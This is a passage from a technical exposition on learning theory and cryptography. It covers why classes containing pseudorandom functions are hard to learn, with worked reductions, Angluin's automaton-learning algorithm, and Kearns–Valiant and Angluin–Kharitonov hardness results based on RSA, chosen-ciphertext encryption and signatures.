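Suppose again that ε = δ = 0.1, and that D tests h on m = 200 fresh inputs and guesses "pseudorandom" if h is right on at least 3/4 of them. On F_s, a hypothesis with error at most 0.1 has an expected score of at least 90%, so it misses the threshold only if its score falls more than 0.15 below the expected value. This happens with probability at most e^(−9), or about 0.00012. On R, each value is a fair coin toss, so h reaches the threshold with probability at most e^(−25), or about 1.4 × 10^(−11). The bound for R assumes that the 200 inputs are all different and that L received none of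 their values during learning. This assumption fails with probability at most mq/2^n + m²/2^(n+1), which is below 10^(−24) even if L received 2^40 values.

D now guesses "pseudorandom" with probability at least 0.8998 on the PRF and almost never on a random function. The remaining error on the PRF comes from L, which may fail in one run out of ten. Running L five times and guessing "pseudorandom" if any of the five hypotheses passes reduces the error from L to about one in 100,000. For the learner with ε = δ = 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 and the same 200 inputs give an advantage of at least 0.66.

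### Learners that barely beat a coin toss

Weak learners need more care because the definition of weak learning doesn't constrain every run. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, require only that a weak learner beat chance by its margin with probability at least 2/3. In the remaining runs, its hypothesis may be worse than a coin toss.

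This can ruin the test with one fresh input. Suppose that L outputs a hypothesis that is right on 51% of inputs in two thirds of its runs, and one that is right on 48% of inputs in the remaining third. The probability that h is right at a fresh input is then

(2/3)(0.51) + (1/3)(0.48) = 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.50.

A random function gives the same result, so the test has no advantage, even though L meets the definition of a weak learner with a margin of 0.01.

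Bogdanov and Rosen, like Kharitonov, avoid the problem by defining error as an average over everything, including the learner's own coin tosses, so the error already includes bad runs. If the overall probability of a correct prediction is 1/2 + γ, one fresh input gives an advantage of at least γ − q/2^(n+1). A PAC-style definition, which has a separate probability of success, needs a threshold.

Let p be the probability that h is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the inputs. D draws m fresh inputs and guesses "pseudorandom" if h is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ/2 of them, halfway between chance and L's promise. A good hypothesis misses this threshold only if the count strays by γ/2, and on a random function h reaches it only if the count strays by γ/2 the other way. By Hoeffding's inequality each has probability at most e^(−mγ²/2). Leaving out the negligible probability of repeated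 inputs, the advantage of D is at least

p(1 − e^(−mγ²/2)) − e^(−mγ²/2) ≥ p − 2e^(−mγ²/2).

The exponential term is at most p/4 as soon as

m ≥ (2/γ²) ln(4/p),

and then the advantage is at least p/2. If p = 1/n^a and γ = 1/n^b, this comes to 2n^(2b)(a ln n + ln 4) fresh inputs, which is polynomial in n, and the advantage 1/(2n^a) is not negligible. So a class that contains a PRF has no efficient weak learner either, even one that rarely succeeds.

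| Probability of success p | Margin γ | Fresh inputs needed | Advantage at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 23 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0.01 | about 35,800 | 1/3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 119,800 | 0.005 |
| 1/128 | 1/128 | about 204,400 | 1/256 |

The sample size depends far more on the margin than on the probability of success. Among m coin tosses, the fraction of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√m). Detecting a margin of γ requires this deviation to be well below γ, which takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses. The sample size also includes a logarithmic factor because the test must raise false alarms on random functions less often than L succeeds.

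If all one wants is a contradiction with the definition of a PRF, two fresh inputs already suffice. Let D guess "pseudorandom" if h is right at both or wrong at both. When h is right on a fraction a of the inputs, this happens with probability

a² + (1−a)² = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)²,

which is never below 1/2. A run that does worse than chance now adds to the advantage instead of cancelling it, and the total is at least 2pγ², again leaving out repeated inputs. For p = 2/3 and γ = 0.01 that is only about 0.00013, against 1/3 for the threshold test. But if p and γ are both at least 1/polynomial, so is 2pγ².

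### Families that the test exposes

The parities are a useful check on this proof by contradiction. They are learnable and not pseudorandom, so D should distinguish them from random functions.

The learner queries the n unit vectors and outputs the parity h that fits the answers. If g is a parity, h equals g and D always guesses "pseudorandom". If g is random, the learner still outputs a parity, since any n answers fit exactly one. This parity matches g at the n unit vectors, and at each other input with probability 1/2. With n = 4, for example, h matches g at the 4 unit vectors and at an average of 6 of the other 12 inputs, or 10 out of 16. The formula gives the same number, 1/2 + 4/2^5 = 0.625, so the upper bound for random functions is exact here. For n = 128, the excess over 1/2 is 2^(−122), and D has an advantage of almost 1/2.

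A sharper check uses a family of functions that Bogdanov and Rosen discuss in another context. Each function is a polynomial with q secret coefficients over a finite field with 2^n elements, so its inputs and outputs are n-bit strings. The values at any q different inputs are independent and uniformly random, so no distinguisher that makes only q queries has any advantage, however long it runs. But those q values also determine the polynomial, and the standard Lagrange interpolation formula gives its value at any other input. With q = 2, for example, the function is a straight line, and any two points on it determine the rest. A learner that interpolates makes q queries, and D then makes one more at a fresh input, which raises the advantage from 0 to nearly 1.

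Monotone functions illustrate the weak version. Kearns, Li and Valiant's learner for them has a margin of order 1/n, so the threshold test needs on the order of n² fresh inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, to tell any family of monotone functions from random ones. A more direct test also tells them apart. It compares a function's values on two inputs, where the second has a 1 everywhere the first does and in at least one more position. A random function drops from 1 on the first input to 0 on the second with probability 1/4, and a monotone function never does.

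The theorem implies that an algorithm that learns a class can be used to attack the pseudorandom functions (PRFs) in that class. Bogdanov and Rosen recommend taking any algorithm that supposedly learns a class and testing it on the conjectured PRFs in that class.

### Why clever queries and odd hypotheses do not help

Adaptive queries don't help L on a random function. However L chooses its q inputs, the coins for the other inputs are independent of everything it has seen, and the bound depends only on q. On a PRF, D passes L's queries on one at a time, so D's queries are adaptive whenever L's are. The proof therefore needs the PRF to be secure against adaptive distinguishers, as the definition requires. If L uses only random examples, D needs only random examples too, because the fresh input gives it just one more. A weak PRF, which is secure at random inputs, is then enough.

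The proof requires only that D can evaluate the hypothesis h in polynomial time. D only compares h's outputs with those of g, so h may be a circuit, a lookup table, a randomised program, or something that doesn't resemble the functions in C. In Kharitonov's version, the learner never writes down a hypothesis. It requests an input to predict and later outputs a one-bit prediction. The contents of its memory when it makes the request, together with the rest of its program, serve as h.

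Binnendyk (2021), in *Pseudo-random functions and uniform learnability*, justifies the random case differently, by counting. A learner has only so many possible outputs, and Boolean functions vastly outnumber them, so most functions have almost no correlation with any output. Hoeffding's inequality puts numbers on this. A fixed hypothesis agrees with R on 3/4 of all inputs with probability at most e^(−2^n/8), and there are fewer than 2^(b+1) hypotheses with descriptions of at most b bits. For n = 128, even if b is a trillion, the probability that any of them agrees with R that well is below

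2^(10^12 + 1) · e^(−2^125),

which is zero for every practical purpose. The coin argument covers hypotheses of any length but has to count the inputs that L saw. The counting argument needs a short hypothesis, which a polynomial-time learner always produces, and in exchange it allows L to see anything, including the complete table of R's values.

That difference matters for quantum learners because a quantum membership query can involve all 2^n inputs in superposition. After one such query, we can no longer divide the inputs into those L has seen and those it hasn't. The counting argument still applies as long as the hypothesis has a short description. So if a PRF is secure against quantum distinguishers that make quantum queries, the reduction rules out quantum learners too. Arunachalam and colleagues derive hard concept classes from PRFs in this way, and their results under the uniform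 distribution hold even for learners with quantum membership queries.

### Hypotheses that look up the answer

The proof breaks if h can query the target while D evaluates it. A learner could then immediately output the hypothesis "query the target at x and return the answer", which is correct for every function. Even when g was R, h would have the value of R(x) before making its prediction. It would therefore match g at every fresh input whether g was F_s or R, and D would have no advantage.

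Formal versions of the argument therefore stop the learner's queries before the test. Goldreich and colleagues end the algorithm's access to the function once it has chosen its test input, and Kharitonov allows no queries after the learner receives the input whose value it must predict.

These rules are stricter than the proof requires. D could pass on any queries that h makes at inputs other than x, and R(x) would still be a random bit independent of the answers. So a PRF's value at a random x stays unpredictable even to a hypothesis that can query the function at any other input after seeing x. Such queries would help greatly with some classes. For example, a parity f satisfies f(x) = f(x + a) + f(a), where the sums are modulo 2 in each position. A hypothesis that could query f at x + a and at a, for some a that is neither x nor the all-zero string, would predict every parity perfectly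 with no learning phase.

### Where the argument was first written out

Valiant stated the conclusion in 1984 without a proof. Kharitonov (1993) refers readers to Pitt and Warmuth's *Prediction-Preserving Reducibility* (1990) for the formal presentation. The core of the argument predates Valiant's paper. It appears in a November 1983 technical memo by Goldreich and colleagues, as an examination they call the "Query-and-Learn test".

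In the memo, an algorithm queries a function f from some family, then chooses an input x that it has not queried, called its "chosen exam". It loses access to f and receives a string that is, with equal probability, either f(x) or random, and it must decide which. The memo's theorem is that every efficient algorithm fails this exam if and only if the family is pseudorandom, meaning that it passes all polynomial-time statistical tests. The memo's only argument for turning a successful algorithm into a statistical test is one sentence stating that no algorithm can succeed on a random function.

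The 1986 journal version gives the full proof for an exam in which the algorithm chooses an input x, sees f(x) and a random string in random order, and has to pick out f(x). The test runs the algorithm, answers its queries using the function being tested, sets the exam and checks the result. If the function is random, both strings are random, so the algorithm is right with probability exactly 1/2. This probability needs no correction for repeated inputs, because the algorithm may not choose an x it has already queried. The exam involves no hypothesis, ε or δ. It is an easier task than PAC learning, since the algorithm chooses the input and only has to recognise the right answer, so ruling out success at it is a stronger result.

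Goldreich and colleagues also prove the other direction, from a test T to an examinee. Suppose that T makes P queries and outputs 1 with a probability that is higher by 1/Q on the family than on random functions. The examinee picks i at random from 0 to P − 1 and runs T, answering its first i queries truthfully. It names T's next query as its exam, gives T one of the two strings it receives, chosen at random, and answers all later queries with random strings. If T outputs 1, it declares that the string it passed on was f(x), and otherwise that it was the random one. Write p_i for the probability that T outputs 1 when its first i answers are true and the rest are random. The examinee is right with probability

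(1/P) · Σ ½[(1 − p_i) + p_(i+1)] = 1/2 + (p_P − p_0)/(2P) ≥ 1/2 + 1/(2PQ),

where the sum runs over i from 0 to P − 1 and all but two of its terms cancel.

This does not turn every distinguisher into a learner, because T chooses the exam input, and doing well on that input may not help predict the function's values on others. Suppose we change a PRF so that its value at the all-zero string is 0 for every key. One query at that string now distinguishes the family from random functions with advantage 1/2, and the corresponding examinee does well by always choosing that string as its exam. But the change affects only one of the 2^n inputs, so the new family is as hard to learn as the old one.

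## What exactly the theorem rules out

A PAC learner must succeed on every target in its class, so failure on one target shows that an algorithm doesn't learn the class. The reduction from a learner to a distinguisher proves much more, because the distinguisher's advantage is an average over all keys.

Let {F_s} be a PRF with n-bit keys, n-bit inputs and one-bit outputs. For every polynomial-time learner L with membership queries and every polynomial p, there is a length N such that for all n ≥ N,

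Pr_s[L succeeds on F_s with probability at least 1/p(n)] < 1/p(n).

Here s is a uniformly random n-bit key, and L succeeds if its hypothesis is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/p(n) of all inputs. If p(n) = 100 and n is large enough, fewer than 1% of the keys give L at least a 1% chance of being right on at least 51% of the inputs. A larger p makes success easier and also tightens the bound on the fraction of keys. So for any fixed p, the keys on which L succeeds with probability at least 1/p(n) are a negligible fraction of all keys. We call these keys exposed to L.

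### Nearly every key, but not all of them

Suppose the inequality failed at infinitely many lengths n. At each of them, a random key would be exposed with probability at least 1/p(n), so L would succeed on a random key with probability at least 1/p(n)². The threshold test for weak learners would then distinguish the PRF from a random function with advantage at least 1/(2p(n)²), which contradicts the definition of a PRF.

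The GGM function from the earlier example has 128-bit inputs and a security bound of 2^(−53) against distinguishers that make 2^20 queries. By the same calculation, a learner within the limits on size and queries can have an even chance of reaching 90% accuracy on at most about one key in 2^52. This bound would still allow that level of success on about 2^76 of the 2^128 keys.

Some PRFs have many exposed keys. Given any PRF, we can replace F_s with the constant function 0 whenever the first half of s is all zeros. Then 2^(n/2) keys give a function that anyone can learn. The new family is still pseudorandom, because a random key has this form with probability 2^(−n/2), so the change adds at most 2^(−n/2) to any distinguisher's advantage.

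For every key s, some learner succeeds on F_s because its program contains s and it can output a circuit for F_s without making a query. No finite function is therefore hard for all learners, so in the theorem the learner must be fixed before the targets on which it fails are chosen. Storing a key also helps distinguishers. Bogdanov and Rosen note that no PRF can keep the advantage down to 2^(−n), even against distinguishers only slightly larger than the key.

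### One sequence that defeats every program

A programmer can build any finite function into a learner, but not an arbitrary infinite sequence of functions. Draw a random n-bit key s_n for every length n, and fix a learner L and a polynomial p. The probability that s_n is exposed to L is negligible, so it eventually falls below 1/n². For large N, the probability that any key beyond length N is exposed is then at most

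1/(N+1)² + 1/(N+2)² + … < 1/N,

which tends to 0 as N grows. With probability 1, therefore, only finitely many keys in the sequence are exposed to L. This is an instance of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which applies whenever the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum.

Each program is a finite text, so there are only countably many programs, and we need only consider the polynomials n, n², n³ and so on. The union of countably many events of probability 0 also has probability 0. So with probability 1, the same sequence of keys defeats every polynomial-time learner at all but finitely many lengths.

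It follows that if PRFs exist, there is a concept class with just one function for each n, computed by polynomial-size circuits, that no polynomial-time program can learn. A learner that knew which function went with each n would need no examples. But no polynomial-time program can compute the key s_n from n, because a learner could use such a program to write down the target, which would make the class learnable.

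This argument does not cover learners with stored advice. Such a learner receives a string of polynomial length for each n, which could be s_n itself. There are uncountably many advice sequences, so one can no longer add up the failures over all learners. But if the advice is fixed before the keys are drawn, the learner again fails on nearly all keys, provided that the PRF is secure against distinguishers with advice. Bogdanov and Rosen's definition includes this condition because it models distinguishers as circuits, which can store different advice for each length.

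### Circuit size and key length

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant state that if a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time algorithm learns the class of circuits with at most p(n) gates. The polynomial depends on the PRF, but shortening the key can make it as small as one likes.

Suppose a PRF with λ-bit keys and λ-bit inputs has circuits with λ^4 gates. To get a function of n bits, we can set λ = n^(1/8), apply the PRF to the first λ bits and ignore the others. The circuit then has only √n gates. A learner that runs in time polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in λ, because n = λ^8, so it still fails. The same argument works when λ is any smaller fixed positive power of n, so even circuits with n^0.01 gates are hard to learn if one-way functions exist.

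These functions are not pseudorandom on n-bit inputs, because flipping an ignored bit never changes the value. *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and the Black-Box Natural Proof Barrier* (Fan, Li and Yang, 2021) shows that a PRF on n-bit inputs needs at least 2n gates, minus a constant, if each gate may compute any function of two bits. If polynomial-size PRFs exist at all, 2n + o(n) gates are enough, where o(n) grows more slowly than n. The construction uses Levin's method of hashing the input to a much shorter string before applying the PRF. So circuits with n gates are too small to compute a PRF on n-bit inputs, but they are still hard to learn.

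A shorter key makes the function less secure. Suppose the PRF with λ^4 gates is secure against distinguishers that run in time 2^(√λ), meaning that their advantage is at most 2^(−√λ). Then λ determines both the circuit size and how long a distinguisher can run without breaking the function's security.

| Key length λ | Circuit size | Secure against time |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/8) | √n | 2^(n^(1/16)) |
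| n | n^4 | 2^(√n) |
| n^3 | n^12 | 2^(n^1.5) |

In the last row, the key is longer than the input, and we pad the input with zeros. A distinguisher has enough time to read all 2^n values and still can't tell them from random bits. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) attributes the long key to Razborov and Rudich, who used it to show that certain methods cannot prove lower bounds on circuit size. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) gives a version for any pseudorandom generator with k-bit seeds that is computable by circuits of size about k^c and secure against circuits with 2^(k^ε) gates.

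For learners, the long key means that practically nothing beats memorisation. By the reduction, a learner that sees q values and stays within the time limit predicts the value at a fresh input with probability at most

1/2 + q/2^(n+1) + 2^(−n^1.5).

A learner that stores q values and tosses a coin at all other inputs already achieves 1/2 + q/2^(n+1).

Fan and colleagues' smallest circuits lose security for a different reason. Their hash function uses few gates, but it collides with probability roughly 2^(−(log n)²), ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. The resulting PRF is therefore secure only against attackers running in roughly quasi-polynomial time, however strong the original PRF was. An earlier hash function by Ishai and colleagues avoids this loss but uses a larger constant multiple of n gates. Fan and colleagues leave open whether 2n + o(n) gates are enough for subexponential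 security, meaning security against attackers running in time 2^(n^ε) for some ε > 0.

### Lengths, running times and margins

A PRF must be secure at all sufficiently large lengths, so each learner fails at all sufficiently large lengths. Security at only infinitely many lengths would give a weaker result. Consider a class that contains a PRF when n is even and only the parities when n is odd. No efficient algorithm learns this class, since a learner must succeed at every length, but the parity learner succeeds at every odd n. Neither version guarantees anything at a specific length such as n = 128, because the theorem might begin to apply only at larger lengths. Guarantees at a fixed length require concrete bounds like the one for the GGM function.

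The security level also determines which running times the theorem excludes. If a PRF is secure only against polynomial-time distinguishers, it may still have a learner that takes n^(log n) steps. Subexponential security excludes that learner, and exponential security excludes learners that take up to 2^(αn) steps for some constant α > 0. These comparisons can mislead at small lengths. At n = 128, 2^(√n) is only about 2,500, less than n² = 16,384, and 2^(√n) overtakes n^(log2 n) only beyond n = 65,536.

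Building a PRF from a one-way function weakens these guarantees. For a one-way function with n-bit inputs, the original generator of Håstad and colleagues has a seed of about m = n^8 bits. If the function resists attacks that take 2^(√n) steps, that bound is only 2^(m^(1/16)) in terms of the seed length, which is still subexponential but has a much smaller exponent.

The required margin over chance also matters, because every function is learnable if the margin is small enough. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a learner that makes no queries and outputs a random quadratic polynomial in the input bits, modulo 2. For any target function, with probability at least 3/32, this polynomial agrees with the target on at least a fraction 1/2 + 2^(−n/2)/4 of the inputs. The bound holds because the number of inputs on which they agree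 typically differs from 2^(n−1) by an amount of order 2^(n/2), and the difference is positive half the time.

Oliveira also proves that classical learners can't do this reliably if one-way functions with subexponential security exist. In that case, for some fixed k, no classical learner with running time far below 2^(n/2) achieves a margin of order 2^(−n/2) on every circuit of size n^k with probability at least some constant above 1/2. A polynomial number of fresh inputs is too few to detect such a small margin, so the distinguisher evaluates the hypothesis on all 2^n inputs. Oliveira makes the key long enough that the PRF is secure even against a distinguisher with this running time.

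### Inputs that are not uniformly random

The uniform distribution is not essential to the theorem. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, whose main subject is learning from inputs that an efficient program can generate, show that PRFs are hard to learn on any set H with more than polynomially many inputs. Suppose that a learner sees m random examples from some distribution and has expected error ε. Let α be the probability that one further random input repeats one of the m inputs. Then some distinguisher has advantage at least

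1/2 − ε − α/2.

If the distribution is uniform on H, α is at most m/|H|. With a million examples, a set H of 2^40 inputs and ε = 0.1, the advantage is just under 0.4.

The distinguisher in this proof doesn't draw random inputs from H, which may be hard to do. The expected advantage over random inputs is at least the stated value, so some fixed list of m + 1 inputs achieves at least that value, and the distinguisher stores that list as advice. This is why Blanc and colleagues require the PRF to be secure against programs with advice. Learning remains hard even with membership queries, because q queries include a random test input from H with probability at most q/|H|.

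A lookup table is enough to learn any target when k inputs carry all of the probability and k is small. If one of these inputs has probability w, then m examples all miss it with probability (1−w)^m. It therefore adds at most w(1−w)^m to the table's expected error, and this is never more than 1/(em). The total expected error is at most k/(em), so for 1,000 inputs, a table built from about 37,000 examples has an expected error of at most 1%.

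Between these extremes, a function can be easy to learn roughly but hard to learn accurately. For example, one input might have probability 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 divided evenly among the others. A learner that stores the value at the common input and guesses a random bit elsewhere has error 0.005. Here α is almost exactly 0.99 and the advantage in the formula is about 0.005 − ε, so no efficient learner can have an error noticeably below 0.005 on a PRF.

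### Larger and smaller classes

Every class that contains a PRF is hard to learn, but its subclasses may not be. For example, polynomial-size circuits include the parities, which are easy to learn. As Kearns and Valiant point out, general circuits are far more powerful than the formulas, decision trees and finite automata that learning theorists study most, so hardness for circuits doesn't imply hardness for those classes.

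The difficulty of learning a class made up of only some of a PRF's functions depends partly on how many keys remain. Publishing 20 bits of the key leaves about a millionth of the keys possible. For large n the class is still hard, because a learner can succeed on only a negligible fraction of all keys, which is also a negligible fraction of those that remain. Publishing all but 20 bits leaves only about a million keys, and a learner can try them all. Between these cases, the difficulty depends on the PRF family. For example, the PRF that becomes constant when half of its key bits are zero is trivial to learn on the 2^(n/2) keys that meet this condition.

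### Hard to predict but easy to recognise

The theorem shows that a pseudorandom function is unpredictable, but unpredictable functions need not be pseudorandom. Naor and Reingold, in *From Unpredictability to Indistinguishability*, call a function family unpredictable if an efficient program that queries the function at inputs of its choice has only a negligible chance of then naming a new input and giving the correct value there. Message authentication codes need this property. They attach F_s(x) to a message x as a tag, so that nobody without the key s can produce a valid tag for a new message.

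If g_s is unpredictable, then so is the function that maps each n-bit input x to x followed by g_s(x), because predicting its value at a new input requires predicting g_s(x). But one query distinguishes this function from a random function, whose value at x begins with x with probability only 2^(−n).

If the predictor chooses the test input, as in the exam of Goldreich and colleagues, one-bit functions are hard to predict exactly when they are hard to distinguish from random functions. This equivalence fails when the test input is random, as in PAC learning. For example, the functions that ignore most of their input bits are hard to predict at random inputs but easy to distinguish from random functions.

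A function can also fail to be pseudorandom because it is biased. If s and t are independent keys of a PRF, then F_s(x) AND F_t(x) equals 1 on about a quarter of all inputs. A distinguisher can detect this by counting 1s, and a hypothesis that always answers 0 has an error of about 1/4. No efficient learner does noticeably better, because if two random functions replaced F_s and F_t, each unseen value would be 0 with probability 3/4.

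Naor and Reingold give a simple way to turn an unpredictable function g_s with long outputs into a PRF with one-bit outputs. The new key consists of s and a random string r, and the output on x is the parity of the bits of g_s(x) in the positions where r has a 1. The string r must stay secret. They construct an unpredictable function for which this parity is always 0 when x = r, so anyone who knows r can distinguish the result from a random function by querying it at r.

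### Learners and targets outside the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover learners that have time to search all the keys or that see more than the function's values. A learner that receives the key, or a circuit for F_s, can output what it received. Bogdanov and Rosen contrast PRFs in this respect with public hash functions that cryptographers treat as random even though everyone can read their code.

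Seeing even a small part of the computation can be enough to predict the function better than chance. In the GGM construction, the label of the root's left child determines the function's values at all inputs that begin with 0. A learner given this label can compute half of the values exactly and guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 75%.

The theorem also assumes that the key is random. If the targets are chosen some other way, the hard keys may never come up. For example, a PRF can be constant whenever the first half of its key is all zeros, so a process that always chose such keys would produce only functions that are easy to learn. Similarly, a learner may succeed on the polynomial-size circuits that arise in a particular application if these are rarely pseudorandom functions with random keys.

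## Random examples against chosen queries, 1989 to 1995

A proof that a class is hard to learn from random examples doesn't necessarily apply to a learner that can also make membership queries. Finite automata are an example. Dana Angluin published an algorithm in 1987 that learns them efficiently with queries, and in 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption to show that they are hard to learn from random examples alone. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn in both settings, so they don't separate the two kinds of learner.

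### An eavesdropper who makes her own examples

In public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, Alice publishes a program f that encrypts messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Bob encrypts a message x and sends f(x) over a line that Eve is tapping. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, treat Eve as a learner. She can run Alice's program on as many messages x as she likes, and each pair (f(x), x) is an example of the decryption function at the input f(x). If the decryption function were learnable from random examples, she could learn a hypothesis that also decrypts Bob's messages. So the decryption function of a secure system is hard to learn, even though a small circuit with Alice's key built in can compute it.

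One of their examples is the RSA system. Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq and an exponent e. The encryption of x is the remainder when x^e is divided by N. To decrypt y, she computes y^d modulo N, using a secret exponent d that she can find because she knows p and q. With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, N is 33 and d is 7. If Eve picks the message 8, she computes 8³ = 512, which leaves remainder 17, so she knows that the input 17 decrypts to 8. The learning problem needs a function with one-bit values, so the target returns only the last bit of the message, which is 0 here. Alexi and colleagues had proved that predicting this bit noticeably better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message, so even a weak learner would break RSA.

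This shows that circuits are hard to learn, which already followed from pseudorandom functions. To reach simpler classes, Kearns and Valiant made decryption easier without making the system less secure. The slow part of computing y^d is a long chain of squarings, so they included the results in the input. The input becomes y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N, followed by N and e. In the small example, the list for y = 17 begins 17, 25, 31. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption only has to multiply these three numbers and reduce the product, 13,175, to its remainder, 8. Servedio quotes Angluin's description of the squarings as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant". Eve can compute them herself, so the longer input gives her no new information. Its length is still polynomial, at about 4.2 million bits for a 2,048-bit N.

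Circuits of two-input gates can multiply the chosen numbers in depth that grows like log n, and any such circuit has an equivalent Boolean formula of polynomial size. Kearns and Valiant conclude that if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm even weakly learns polynomial-size formulas in the distribution-free model. The same holds for threshold circuits of some constant depth, in which each gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. They also prove both results by assuming instead that it is hard to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4), or that it is hard to recognise squares modulo N.

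The argument depends on the distribution, which gives positive probability only to properly formed lists of powers. The target is 0 on every other string. Under the uniform distribution, almost no string is such a list, so the constant hypothesis 0 would be correct on almost every string.

### From formulas to finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads its input once from left to right, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects according to its last state. Pitt and Warmuth had shown how to turn an efficient learner for automata into one for formulas. A machine with very little memory can evaluate a formula if it can reread the input. An automaton can't go back, but if the input w is repeated many times, as www…w, it can imitate the machine by moving on to the next copy whenever the machine would go back. Its states record the machine's small memory and current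 position, so polynomially many are enough. To learn a formula, one repeats each example the required number of times and passes it to the learner for automata.

This works for random examples, but a learner with queries can ask about a string whose copies disagree. The automaton's value on such a string doesn't correspond to any value of the formula, so nobody who sees only the formula's values can answer the query. An automaton that rejected all such strings would need 2^n states, because it would have to remember all n bits of the first copy to compare them with the second.

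### How Angluin's algorithm finds the states

Angluin's L* algorithm makes membership queries and also proposes complete automata. If a proposal is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, a string that the proposal classifies incorrectly. *Learning Automata* (2024) describes the steps. The learner keeps a table with prefixes as rows and endings as columns, and fills in each entry by querying the prefix followed by the ending. If two prefixes have different rows, some ending gives different results after them, so they must lead to different states.

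Suppose the target accepts a string if the number of 1s in it is a multiple of three. The learner starts with the empty prefix and the empty ending. The target accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the prefix 1 gets its own row. Adding one more symbol to either prefix produces no new kind of row, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings without a 1. It receives the counterexample 111 and adds it and its prefixes to the table. Now 1 and 11 have the same entry, since the target rejects both, but adding a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The learner therefore adds the ending 1 as a column.

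| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows agree, which leaves three states. The table also gives the transitions. For example, 111 has the same row as the empty prefix, so reading a 1 after 11 returns the automaton to its starting state. The second proposal is correct.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new kind of row, and there can't be more kinds of row than the target has states. The learner therefore makes at most m proposals for a target with m states. The PAC model doesn't provide counterexamples, but Angluin shows that random examples can replace them. The learner tests its i-th proposal on (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε fresh examples and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. If the i-th proposal has error above ε, it passes with probability at most δ/2^i, and these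 probabilities add up to at most δ. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first proposal takes 530 examples and the tenth takes 1,154.

Kearns and Valiant note that the two results together prove, under their assumptions, that membership queries make a learner more powerful. The extra power comes from querying strings whose copies disagree. Angluin and Kharitonov report in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) that finite automata become hard to learn again if the learner can't query strings outside the set that the reduction uses.

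### Encryption that withstands decryption requests

A membership query to a decryption function is a request to decrypt a string of the learner's choice. Eve cannot make such requests, so the argument of Kearns and Valiant does not cover them, and such requests break one of the systems they use. This system encrypts a number essentially by squaring it modulo a Blum integer N. A square modulo N has four roots, only one of which counts as the message, and anyone who knows two roots that are not negatives of each other can factor N. For example, 5 and 16 both have the square 25 modulo 33, and their difference is 11, a factor of 33. A learner can square a random number and request the decryption, and about half the time the root it gets back lets it factor N. Each query returns only the last bit of the message, but the theorem of Alexi and colleagues recovers the whole root from such bits. The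 reduction that proves this class hard to learn from examples is therefore also an efficient algorithm for learning it with queries.

Angluin and Kharitonov therefore start from encryption that is secure against a chosen-ciphertext attack. In this attack, the attacker first requests decryptions of any strings it likes. It then receives the encryption of a random bit and has to guess the bit without further requests. Suppose that some learner with queries can learn the decryption functions of such a system. The attacker runs it as follows:

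1. When the learner makes a membership query, request the decryption of that string and return the answer.
2. When the learner asks for a random example, toss a coin for a bit b, encrypt b with the public program, and return the result with the label b.
3. When the learner is ready to predict, give it the challenge and repeat its prediction.

If the learner predicts correctly with probability 3/4, so does the attacker, and the system is not secure. The proof closely resembles the reduction from a learner to a test for pseudorandomness, but uses a decryption function instead of a pseudorandom one.

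Naor and Yung had just constructed the first public-key system with this kind of security, assuming that squares modulo N are hard to recognise. Improved versions could use any of Kearns and Valiant's three assumptions. Angluin and Kharitonov simplified decryption with the same kinds of techniques to show that Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn even with queries. In 1993, Kharitonov extended this kind of hardness to the uniform distribution.

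Their theorem also covers intersections of several finite automata, which accept a string only if every automaton accepts it. Such an intersection can reject strings whose copies disagree, because each automaton needs to check only one position across all the copies. It can therefore answer the queries that a single automaton could not.

A similar trick works for formulas that use each variable at most three times. It gives each occurrence of a variable its own copy and adds a circle of checks, in which the first copy implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on until the last implies the first. The checks all hold only if the copies are equal, and each copy appears once in the original formula and twice in the circle. Formulas that use each variable only once can be learned with queries, so allowing up to three uses is enough to make the problem hard.

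### Signatures that make queries worthless

A DNF formula is an OR of conjunctions, which are called its terms. Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNF formulas are efficiently learnable, with or without queries. Encryption did not settle the question because nobody could express the decryption functions as small DNF formulas. Angluin and Kharitonov proved a different kind of result. If there are one-way functions that no polynomial-size circuits can invert, then either DNF formulas are learnable from random examples alone, or they are not learnable even with queries. (In the first case, the learner is sure to work only for distributions that polynomial-size circuits can generate.)

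The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can verify a signature. In a secure scheme, an attacker who has obtained signatures on many messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

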